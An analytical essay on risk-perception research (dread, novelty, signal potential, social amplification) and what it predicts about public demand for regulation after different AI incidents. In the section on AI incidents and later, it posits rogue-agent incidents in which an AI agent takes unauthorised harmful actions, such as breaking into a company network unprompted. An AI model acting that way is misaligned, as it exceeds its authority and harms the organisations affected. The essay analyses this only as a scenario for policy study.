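# Dread, novelty and public demand for regulation after different AI incidents

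## How researchers measure fear of a hazard and the wish to regulate it

Risk perception researchers study how people judge the dangers of activities and technologies such as driving, vaccination and nuclear power. Psychologists in the United States made this a quantitative field in the 1970s. Paul Slovic wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that its practical aim is to help those who manage hazards anticipate how the public will respond to them. The field's best-known finding is that people's fear of a hazard and their wish to see it regulated correlate more closely with qualities such as dread and novelty than with the number of people it kills.

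The standard illustration is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, and analysts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Yet regulators became stricter with the nuclear industry, operators around the world ran their reactors less, and reactors became more expensive to build and run. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein judged that these consequences were far greater than the property damage and the cleanup. Few accidents that killed many people have cost an industry as much. Risk analysts had proposed formulas in which the social cost of an accident grows with N<sup>α</sup>, where N is the number of people it kills. When N is zero, such a formula gives a cost of zero for any positive α, so something other than deaths must have driven the reaction.

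### From behaviour to questionnaires

In 1969, Chauncey Starr made the first systematic attempt to find out how much risk people accept. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, researchers can infer how much risk people find acceptable from records of deaths and economic benefits, without asking them. This method is called revealed preference. Starr applied it to several industries and activities, and concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit and that people accept far more risk from activities they choose than from those they don't.

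Road deaths show what drivers put up with, which may be quite different from what they would choose if they knew the figures or had a say in the rules. Such doubts led Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) to ask people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?*, they gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a long questionnaire about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Respondents generally judged current risks to be too high.

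Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. People rate many hazards on numerical scales, and researchers analyse the ratings statistically to find what drives perceived risk. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, as distinct from the deaths or damage they should expect from it.

### How a psychometric study works

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They kept the wording as close to the original as they could, so their account is a good guide to the procedure.

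Researchers start with a list of hazards. The 1978 list included bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The researcher usually chooses both the hazards and the scales for rating them, but McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, drew up 65 items and 30 scales with the help of focus groups before asking 68 students for ratings.

Respondents then judge overall risk. They consider the chance of dying from each activity, rank the 30 items, and give the least risky one a score of 10. They score the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as that one gets 20. They have to ignore benefits, which a separate group judged in both studies.

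The next question, which comes closest to measuring the wish to regulate, asks respondents whether the risk of each activity is acceptable, too high, or lower than it needs to be. The instructions link "too high" to serious action, such as legislation to restrict the activity. Respondents who find an activity too risky also state how many times safer it would have to become, and this number is the "risk adjustment factor". A factor of 1 means that the present risk is acceptable, and a factor of 8 means that it should fall to an eighth. Half of all judgements in 1978 were that an activity should be safer, compared with about a quarter in 2013.

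Finally, participants rate the qualities of each hazard on nine seven-point scales. The table shows the two ends of each scale and the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for nuclear power and bicycles.

| Quality of the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 1.82 |
| Timing of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 3.14 |
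| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.22 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.29 |
| Personal control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 5.42 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 6.42 |
| Deaths at one time | one by one | large numbers at once | 5.97 | 2.33 |
| Dread | people live with it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 |

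These figures are averages across respondents, and most psychometric studies analyze only such averages. With thirty hazards and nine scales, that leaves 270 numbers, which don't show how respondents differed from one another.

The researcher then checks which scales in the grid move together. A correlation of 1 between two scales means that their scores rise and fall in exact proportion across the hazards, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. In the 2013 data, the two knowledge scales correlated at 0.85, so hazards rated as poorly understood by science also tended to be rated as poorly understood by the people exposed to them. Voluntariness and control correlated at −0.80. This correlation is negative because a high score means "involuntary" on the first scale and "controllable" on the second, so the risks that people do not choose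 were generally also the ones they felt unable to control.

Because so many scales overlap, nine scores per hazard carry much less than nine separate pieces of information. Factor analysis is the technique for finding out how much less. It looks for a few underlying quantities, the factors, from which one can approximately rebuild all the original ratings. With two factors the model is

z<sub>ij</sub> ≈ a<sub>j1</sub>F<sub>i1</sub> + a<sub>j2</sub>F<sub>i2</sub>

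where z<sub>ij</sub> is the average rating of hazard i on scale j, after the researcher has put all the scales on a common footing; F<sub>i1</sub> and F<sub>i2</sub> are the hazard's scores on the two factors; and the a's, called loadings, are the correlations between each scale and each factor. In the version that Fox-Glassman and Weber used, principal components, the first factor accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as any single quantity can. The second, uncorrelated with it, accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

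For example, the dread scale in 2013 had a loading of 0.90 on one factor and −0.20 on the other. The squares of these loadings add up to 0.85, so the two factors together account for 85% of the variation in dread ratings across the 30 hazards. For all nine scales the figure was 84%, so two scores per hazard capture most of the information in the nine ratings. A third factor would have added only 6 percentage points.

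Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it and choosing a label that fits, which takes some judgement. In the 1978 data, the scales for dread and for mass death loaded almost equally on both factors, and Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The labels that lasted, "dread risk" and "unknown risk", come from later work with longer lists of hazards and scales.

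### Where the public and the experts part

The most quoted result of this research is a ranking of 30 activities by risk, with rank 1 the riskiest. Slovic and colleagues compared experts' rankings with those of League of Women Voters members, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group.

| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
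|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming and X-rays. The Active Club's business people ranked it somewhere in between, so one should be careful about saying what "the public" thinks.

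Ignorance of the death toll is a poor explanation for why lay people and experts rate risks differently. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared risk ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths for the 25 activities where such estimates could be found. The experts' ratings followed the deaths so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual fatalities. Lay ratings followed the deaths only moderately, even though lay people's own estimates of deaths were fairly similar to the technical figures. People who rated nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list therefore meant more by "risk" than annual deaths, and were not simply wrong about how many people it killed in a normal year.

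The ranking has also stayed similar over time. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents put the 30 activities in an order that correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 order, with nuclear power second, behind handguns.

### The map of 81 hazards

Every hazard has a score on each of two factors, so researchers can plot hazards as points on a chart. The best-known chart of this kind, which Slovic and colleagues reproduce, shows 81 hazards that people rated on 18 characteristics.

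The horizontal axis is dread risk. People see hazards far to the right as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in whom they harm. The vertical axis is unknown risk, and hazards near the top are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are at the upper right. Nerve gas accidents and nuclear war are at the lower right because people dread them but think they understand them. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are at the upper left, unfamiliar but not frightening, and bicycles and power mowers are at the lower left.

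Slovic and colleagues report that a hazard's position on such a map predicts quite well both how risky lay people consider it and how strictly they want it regulated. They hoped the map would help forecast reactions to particular technologies, such as genetic engineering. None of the 81 hazards is a computing technology.

### Fear, demand and policy

Fear of a hazard and the wish to regulate it do not always go together. In the 1978 data, perceived risk correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with the risk adjustment factor, so the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk cut. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items but an adjustment factor of about 1, meaning that on average respondents were content to leave the risk where it was. The sample of 75 was small, and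 many of the 30 hazards had become safer or more familiar since the 1970s. Even so, a measure of fear cannot stand in for a measure of demand for regulation, meaning the share of a public that wants stricter rules or the strength of that wish. Surveys need a separate question for it.

Enacted policy is an even less direct measure of what people want, because regulators, courts, companies and legislators also shape the law. The costs that followed Three Mile Island are good evidence that an accident without deaths can have huge consequences. But because such institutions were partly responsible for those costs, they are much weaker evidence of how many people asked for those consequences. Public demand is only one part of how an event leads to such effects. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines the broader problem of why events that experts consider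 minor can produce both strong public concern and large effects on society and the economy.

Polls also make it easy to confuse how much regulation people want at a given time with how far an incident changes that demand. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reports that 63% of people opposed nuclear power in 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, but also that opinion had been turning against it throughout the 1970s, so the 63% figure alone doesn't show how much the accident changed opinion. To measure that, one would need answers to the same question from shortly before the accident, and ideally some idea of where opinion was already heading. High existing demand also limits how large a change a poll can record. If 80% of a public already wants stricter rules, even a terrifying incident can add at most 20 percentage points.

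### From hazards to AI incidents

Three kinds of AI incident are a useful test of these ideas because they differ in the type of harm and in who intends it.

In terrorist misuse, people who intend mass harm use an AI system, for example to help them make a biological weapon. In a rogue-agent incident, an AI system takes harmful or unauthorised actions that no person told it to take. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little supervision.) In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people direct an attack on computer systems and use AI to carry out much of it. If an agent breaks into a company's network without instructions, that counts as a rogue-agent incident, even though the damage may look the same as a cyberattack's.

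The argument from the psychology of risk to public reactions after such incidents has four steps:

1. A hazard's qualities, above all how much dread it evokes and how unfamiliar it is, predict how much regulation people demand.
2. An incident raises that demand in proportion to what it signals, that is, how far people take it as a warning that similar or worse incidents are likely.
3. Terrorist misuse, rogue-agent incidents and AI-enabled cyberattacks differ in these qualities and in what they signal.
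4. So the three kinds of incident will provoke different demand for regulation.

The first premise is about the level of demand for regulation and the second is about how much that demand changes after an incident, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. The public might already want strict rules against AI-assisted terrorism and hardly change its view after an attack. An incident with an AI agent, which few people had thought about, might shift opinion much more, but from a lower starting point. "Different demand" could refer to either the level or the change, and the two incidents could rank in opposite order depending on which is meant.

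The evidence for the first premise also may not apply to AI incidents, because it comes mostly from comparing hazards as different as bicycles and nuclear reactors, whereas the AI incidents all involve one broad technology. Slovic and colleagues raised the same problem with railways. Collisions, derailments and fires are all railway accidents, with causes ranging from operator error to mudslides, and they left open whether people would sort such accidents by dread and unfamiliarity, as they sort hazards in general.

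## Dread and catastrophic potential

The premise that a hazard's qualities predict how much regulation people want rests mainly on dread risk. Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* that dread risk, one of the two axes on the map of 81 hazards, is more closely connected with the desire for strict regulation than the other axis, unknown risk. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) found that unknown risk generally correlated only weakly even with perceived risk, while a third factor, the number of people exposed, correlated moderately with it.

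### Three things called dread

"Dread risk" is a statistical cluster of qualities, and fear in the ordinary sense is only one of them. The cluster includes threat to future generations as well as the qualities on the map's horizontal axis. The term combines a gut feeling, a belief that very many people could die, and a belief that nobody is in control.

The dread scale is about gut feeling. Its wording refers to people in general, so a respondent who doesn't fear nuclear power can still rate it 7 because other people seem afraid of it.

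Catastrophic potential is the perceived capacity of a hazard to harm very many people at once. People can believe a hazard has this potential without feeling much about it. Slovic and colleagues note that people who live below great dams generally show little concern about experts' warnings. Shark attacks, by contrast, terrify people but rarely have more than one victim.

Control is harder to measure because the usual questionnaires ask about personal control. A low score doesn't show that a respondent holds the stronger belief that nobody is in control. An airline passenger, for example, has no control over the flight, but the pilot does.

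These distinctions matter little across a long list of hazards because the three usually go together, as they do in nuclear power, or are all absent, as with bicycles. The distinctions may matter more for AI incidents, which people could dread for different reasons. A terrorist who uses AI to help make a biological weapon is in control of a plan that could kill very many people. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network without instructions may kill nobody, but the incident suggests that nobody is in control.

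### One large accident or many small ones

Catastrophic potential is the easiest of the three to make precise, because one can ask how much worse it is for N people to die together than separately. In formulas where the social harm of an accident grows with N<sup>α</sup>, the answer depends on α. If α is 1, an accident that kills 300 people is as bad as 300 accidents that kill one person each. If α is greater than 1, the single large accident is worse.

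Introspection doesn't settle the value of α. Slovic and colleagues point out that someone may be strongly averse to catastrophic loss of life and yet know that a plane crash with 500 deaths upsets them no more than one with 300.

In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people give large accidents substantial extra weight by asking them to choose between two safety rules. Rule A would save 30 lives a year by preventing accidents that kill one person each. Rule B would save 27 lives a year by reducing the chance of an accident that kills 300 people. People who give large accidents substantial extra weight should choose Rule B even though it saves three fewer lives, but over 70% chose Rule A.

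A little arithmetic shows how strong this result is. To save 27 lives a year on average, Rule B has to cut the yearly chance of the 300-death accident by 27/300, or 9 percentage points. Someone who weighs accidents by N<sup>α</sup> should therefore prefer Rule B whenever

0.09 × 300<sup>α</sup> > 30

which is true once α is above about 1.02. So most respondents chose as if a large accident deserved almost no extra weight, or none. They may not have weighed anything, of course, and simply picked the rule that saved more lives. Either way, it is hard to find in their answers the special horror of mass death that the formulas assume.

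Support for Rule B rose from under 30% to about 43% when the researchers made the size of the disaster uncertain. They concluded that people respond more to the lack of a clear upper limit on the worst case than to large numbers as such. An accident that kills exactly 300 people is terrible, but its death toll has a limit. The shift was moderate, though, and Rule B still fell short of a majority.

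### Nuclear power in a disastrous year

Nuclear power shows how extreme people's worst-case estimates can be. The same researchers asked respondents how many people each hazard would kill in an average year, and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year, a number they called the disaster multiplier. For nuclear power, its geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous answers, was about 100. Over 40% of respondents gave a multiplier above 1,000. The rest must therefore have averaged around 20 or less, so respondents disagreed widely about how much deadlier a disastrous year would be.

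The number of deaths each person expects in a disastrous year is their estimate for an average year times their multiplier. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and over 25% expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of American reactors, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the next year. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, because they may have counted later deaths from cancer, which the study's figure excludes, but the gap is still large.

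Many lay respondents were thinking of a disastrous year, which explains much of the gap between lay and expert rankings of nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the difference between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll to disaster potential, but warns against extending this explanation to all 30 activities, since disasters play only a small role in most of them. Four variables together predicted the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in normal and in disastrous years.

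If the same holds for AI, the damage an incident does is a poor guide to how much regulation people demand afterward. Demand should depend more on the incident's signal potential, meaning what it leads people to think the next one could do.

### What drives ratings of dread

Dread and catastrophic potential belong to the same factor, but factor analysis can't show whether people dread hazards because they are catastrophic or because of something else catastrophic hazards have in common. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) tried to find out in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* by reanalysing answers that Slovic and colleagues collected in 1978 and 1979 from 175 people about 90 hazards.

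Gregory and Mendelsohn used regression to estimate how strongly each quality of a hazard predicts its dread rating when the other qualities stay the same. The table gives standardised coefficients, which use standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) as units. A coefficient of 0.45 means that a hazard one standard deviation higher on that quality has a dread rating 0.45 standard deviations higher, other things equal. As a check, they repeated the analysis after reducing every seven-point scale to low, middle and high, and sorting annual deaths into three bands.

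| Quality of the hazard | Dread, original scales | Dread, three-value scales | Perceived risk, original scales | Perceived risk, three-value scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Immediacy of death | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mismatch between who bears the risk and who benefits | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
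| Expected deaths in an average year | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Personal pleasure | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Economic benefit | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.24 |

On the original scales, these qualities, together with voluntariness and newness, explain 75% of the variation in dread and 82% in perceived risk. Voluntariness and newness added little.

Dread and perceived risk are different. Expected deaths clearly predict perceived risk but, on the original scales, hardly predict dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn infer that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread of it or win public support.

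I think the original claim is too strong. On the three-value scales, expected deaths predict dread about as well as catastrophic potential does. Raw death counts are very uneven, so a few hazards with enormous tolls may have hidden this relationship in the original analysis. In both analyses, expected deaths matter much more for perceived risk than for dread.

Threat to future generations also remains a predictor of dread in both versions of the analysis, and it is another harm without an obvious upper limit. Catastrophic potential has a smaller effect on dread than the name of the research might suggest, though it became statistically significant on the original scales once Gregory and Mendelsohn dropped the weakest variables. The effect of immediacy is doubtful because it mostly disappears on the three-value scales and its direction is unclear. Gregory and Mendelsohn report that more immediate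 harm goes with more dread, but they describe a scale running from immediate to delayed, on which a positive coefficient would ordinarily mean the opposite.

The coefficient for catastrophic potential under perceived risk is even stranger. It is negative, which taken literally means that more catastrophic hazards seem less risky. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that smoking and drinking are responsible, since people rate them as very risky although they kill one person at a time. But they also found that the negative effect was specific to technologies, and smoking and drinking aren't technologies. I wouldn't rely on the coefficient, because it was not statistically significant on either version of the scales and several of the qualities overlap, which makes separate estimates unreliable.

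Benefits reduce ratings of both dread and catastrophic potential. People seem to rate a hazard partly by whether it leaves them better or worse off overall, so someone who enjoys using a technology or profits from it may dread it less than someone who faces the same danger without benefiting.

Two omissions make this reanalysis less useful for predictions about AI. Gregory and Mendelsohn removed terrorism and warfare from the list because risk managers don't normally deal with them. They also left out the scale for control, reasoning that a manager can do little about it. We therefore can't learn from their results whether dread of deliberate violence follows the same pattern, or how much a belief that nobody is in control adds to dread.

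### Probability neglect

Even a terrible outcome should worry people less if it is very unlikely. In *Probability Neglect*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when a vivid, frightening outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little thought to its likelihood, even if they know the odds. Probability neglect therefore differs from the availability heuristic, in which people misjudge the odds because they consider an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind.

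The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which Sunstein describes. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The outcome was a $20 penalty for some participants and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a $20 penalty | Median payment to avoid a shock |
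|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the payment rose 18-fold for the penalty but less than 1.5-fold for the shock. The shock would not kill anyone, so the effect seems to require only the gut feeling, not a belief in catastrophe.

Sunstein's own experiment is weaker. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and half the groups read a gruesome description of the cancer. These were the average answers:

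| Risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average amount students were willing to pay by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted a difference in this direction but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, about $123 with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. The percentages differ mainly because students who read the gruesome description were already willing to pay more to remove the smaller risk.

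Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. When the risk was identical, people felt more threatened by the nuclear waste and were more willing to act against it. This outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

People can also neglect small probabilities without strong emotion. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and few people can judge such numbers in isolation. Sunstein accepts this and claims only that emotion makes the neglect worse.

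Probability neglect doesn't always produce alarm, because people often treat a small risk as if it were zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who learned that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025 said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Slovic and colleagues found a similar reluctance to worry about rare hazards in experiments and surveys on insurance. They thought it understandable, because people can only worry about so much.

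Sunstein connects the two reactions by suggesting that people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe". A risk they have ignored for years can suddenly seem intolerable once they notice it, although its probability has hardly changed. If he is right, an incident could sharply increase demand for regulation, out of proportion to what experts learned from it, but only if people had been ignoring the hazard beforehand.

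Sunstein offers little evidence about public demand for regulation. He lists cases in which he thinks people's fear was out of proportion to the probability of harm, including the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the shark attacks of summer 2001 and the anthrax letters later that year, which killed only a handful of people. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) extends the argument to terrorism generally. These cases show attention and government action, but he gives no before-and-after measure of how many people wanted new rules. He also concedes that he can't rigorously separate probability neglect from the availability heuristic or from lobbying by interest groups. The experiments measure what people would pay to avoid a risk, not what they want the law to do.

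### Whether such fear is a mistake

Many researchers on risk perception argue that lay judgments reflect values that death counts omit, and that the public is not simply bad at probability. People care whether victims chose a risk, whether they share in the benefits, and whether the harm could spread to later generations. Judging risk by expected deaths alone means treating these concerns as irrelevant, which is itself a value judgment. Slovic and colleagues thought the lay idea of risk was much richer than that of most technical experts.

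Sunstein agrees that it matters if a death is especially painful or if a danger falls mainly on the poor. But he thinks values explain only some of the disagreement between experts and the public. When people worry far more than experts about sharks, nuclear power or terrorism, he thinks probability neglect is a large part of the reason.

The shock experiment supports him. Someone who particularly hates electric shocks has a good reason to pay more to avoid one than to avoid losing $20, but not to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. A 99% chance of a bad outcome is much worse than a 1% chance, however bad the person considers that outcome.

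The experiment is less persuasive about real hazards, because its participants had no reason to doubt the probabilities. The public usually hears such figures from a company or an official with an interest in reassuring people. Someone who dreads a reactor accident after hearing that the odds are 2,000,000 to 1 against it may be ignoring the number, or may not believe it. Sunstein's real-world cases seldom show which. When choosing between Rule A and Rule B, most people picked the rule that saved more lives, which suggests that people can consider expected deaths when they have definite figures for both options.

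Sunstein makes an exception for uncertainty, by which he means situations where nobody can assign a probability. In those situations, he says, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He thinks the anthrax letters may have been such a case. New kinds of AI incident fit the exception better than shark attacks do. There is no long record from which to calculate how often these incidents will happen or how bad they will get, so it is hard to accuse people of neglecting their probability.

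Whether reassurance can reduce a fear matters more for predicting demand for regulation than whether the fear is justified. Repeating the odds won't help if people are ignoring them, but a better source might help if people distrust the current one. Sandman and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. Comparisons with familiar risks, from a trusted and neutral source, considerably reduced how threatened people felt, although outrage still had almost as much effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

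## Novelty and what an accident signals

Unknown risk, the second factor on the map of hazards, is more useful for predicting how people react to an accident than for predicting how dangerous a technology ordinarily seems, for which it is a poor guide. An accident with a technology people barely know can change their view of it far more than another accident with one they have used for decades.

### What makes a risk unknown

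The qualities behind this factor (newness, harm that people can't observe, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding) often go together but don't have to. Radon, for example, seeps naturally from the ground and isn't new, but people can't see or smell it, and the lung cancer it causes takes years to appear.

A risk can also be poorly understood either because it is hard to understand or because nobody has enough answers about it yet. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists these as separate fear factors. It gives industrial chemicals as an example of the first and connects only the second with fear of new technologies. A clear explanation may help when a risk is hard to understand, but more research is needed when the answers are missing.

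People can continue to fear a technology after it becomes familiar. By 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents thought scientists knew the risks of nuclear power almost as precisely as those of bicycles, yet they still ranked nuclear power near the top for overall risk.

Psychometric questionnaires usually cover whole technologies, but an accident can also be new because a familiar product fails in an unfamiliar way. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common American painkiller, and seven people died. Although painkillers were a familiar product, the poisonings led to large financial losses. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) cites Mitchell's estimates of $2.11 billion for the manufacturer's shareholders and about $4.06 billion for other makers of over-the-counter drugs. A new technology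 can also fail in a familiar way, as when someone riding an electric scooter hits a pothole.

A single rating of how new "AI" is would hide differences between AI incidents. A break-in to a computer network is a familiar crime, even if AI carries out much of it. Terrorists who use AI have a familiar aim but a new means. An AI agent that does harm nobody asked for is a new kind of failure.

### Accidents as warnings

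In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reject formulas based on deaths alone, partly because an accident can also warn people of similar or worse ones. They used two small rating studies to examine this power to warn, called signal potential.

In the first study, 21 women rated ten hypothetical accidents. One of the scales, which ran up to 7, was for how much effort should go into preventing a recurrence. Three of the accidents show how little the ratings depended on deaths:

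| Accident | Deaths | Effort to prevent a recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor accident | 1 | 7.0 |
| Bus crash | 27 | 3.1 |
| Meteorite strike | 4,000 | 2.1 |

No formula in which cost rises with deaths can produce this order. The 21 people were also almost unanimous about the reactor, since their average of 7.0 means that at most one of them gave it less than the maximum score.

The meteorite is a less convincing example than it looks because nobody can do much to prevent a strike, so its low score may mean only that trying would be futile. The scale therefore mixes what an accident signals with how preventable it is. The bus crash is a fairer comparison because better brakes and roads do prevent crashes. It killed 27 times as many people as the reactor accident and received less than half the score. But people already know that buses crash, and may think that someone is already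 working to prevent crashes. With 21 respondents, all women, the exact scores are weak evidence.

In the second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards for signal potential. Across the hazards, these ratings correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the best combination of the two.

The three figures fit together neatly. Squared correlations give shares of the variation, and the shares of two predictors that don't correlate with each other add up:

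0.58² + 0.71² = 0.34 + 0.50 = 0.84

The square root of 0.84 is 0.92, the combined correlation the researchers found, so dread and unfamiliarity contributed almost independently. Either one could give a hazard a high rating for signal potential, and hazards with both got the highest ratings.

Unknown risk accounted for half of the variation in signal potential, and dread for about a third. But with only 30 hazards, the difference between the two correlations (0.71 and 0.58) could be due to chance. A standard test of the difference gives a z-score of about 0.8, below the usual threshold of about 2. It is safer to conclude that novelty matters at least roughly as much as dread than that it matters more.

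Dread best predicts how much regulation people want, but even this weaker conclusion suggests that novelty may matter more for how much that demand changes after an accident. This is uncertain because the students rated how strong a warning an accident would be, and nobody asked them what rules they wanted before and after one.

### Why a first accident teaches more

A simple model shows why unfamiliarity should have this effect even on people who reason well. Suppose someone has watched a technology for n years, and k of those years had a serious accident. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an accident next year as

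(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any evidence came in, every possible accident rate was equally likely.

If a new technology has operated for eight years without a serious accident, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/10, or 10%. An accident in the ninth year raises the estimate to 2/11, or 18%. If an old technology had serious accidents in 49 of the last 98 years, the estimate is 50/100, or 50%, and another year with an accident raises it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. The old technology is much more likely to have an accident, but the new one's first accident changes the estimate more than 16 times as much.

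An accident that kills nobody can still show that a supposedly remote failure is possible. People may then have good reason to revise their estimate of the odds, so a strong reaction is not always probability neglect.

People don't calculate like this, and they also learn about things the formula omits, such as how bad the next accident could be and whether anyone is competent to stop it.

### Three Mile Island and Ginna

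The students rated hazards, not individual accidents, so their ratings can't explain why two accidents with the same technology provoke different reactions. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reports warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and release radioactive material into the air. Kasperson and colleagues have no doubt that these reports increased fear near the plant and around the world. In January 1982, a tube burst at the Ginna nuclear plant in New York State and radioactive steam leaked out. The operators quickly brought the leak under control, and the accident provoked a much smaller reaction than Three Mile Island.

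One explanation is that people judge whether anyone understands the machine by how an accident is handled, such as whether it is followed by a quick repair or by days of contradictory reports. Slovic (1987) treats how companies manage an accident as one factor in how far its effects spread.

Two accidents are too few to establish this. Three Mile Island was also physically worse, since part of the reactor core melted. And it came first, so by 1982 the public had already learned that an American reactor could fail.

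Burns and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because their students rated many events for how incompetently those in charge seemed to be managing such risks. A manufacturer's recall of chocolate bars contaminated with salmonella scored 2.96 on a scale that ran up to 8. News that pancake mixes and other foods contained high levels of EDB, a pesticide that causes cancer, scored 6.60. Both stories were about dangerous food on sale to the public, but the chocolate manufacturer had found the problem and recalled the bars voluntarily.

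### How a signal spreads

Most people learn about a reactor leak or contaminated food from someone else, and what they hear depends on who passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues built their 1988 framework, the social amplification of risk, around this process. They took the term "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal between source and receiver. Anyone who passes on a message may also drop parts of it or add to it.

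The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a report of contamination or a regulator's resignation "in conscience". In the first stage, information about the event passes through scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists and friends, who select from what they hear and interpret it before passing it on. Kasperson and colleagues call them amplification stations.

Heavy coverage can increase fear at this stage, even when it is accurate. Repeated stories draw attention away from other problems, and it is unclear whether reassuring statements can cancel out frightening ones in the same coverage. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports, such as those about the hydrogen bubble, are easy to remember. Symbols also matter, since people associate nuclear energy with a mushroom cloud regardless of the news.

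In the second stage, people use mental shortcuts and their own values to decide what the information means and what to do about it. If a political or social group takes up the issue, its members may become fixed in their views and resist later evidence. People also judge what the event signals. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck that kills many people with a small accident in a reactor or a DNA laboratory. The wreck may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends because people think they understand trains, whereas the small accident may cause great concern if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the risk. Finally, a place or product can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it altogether.

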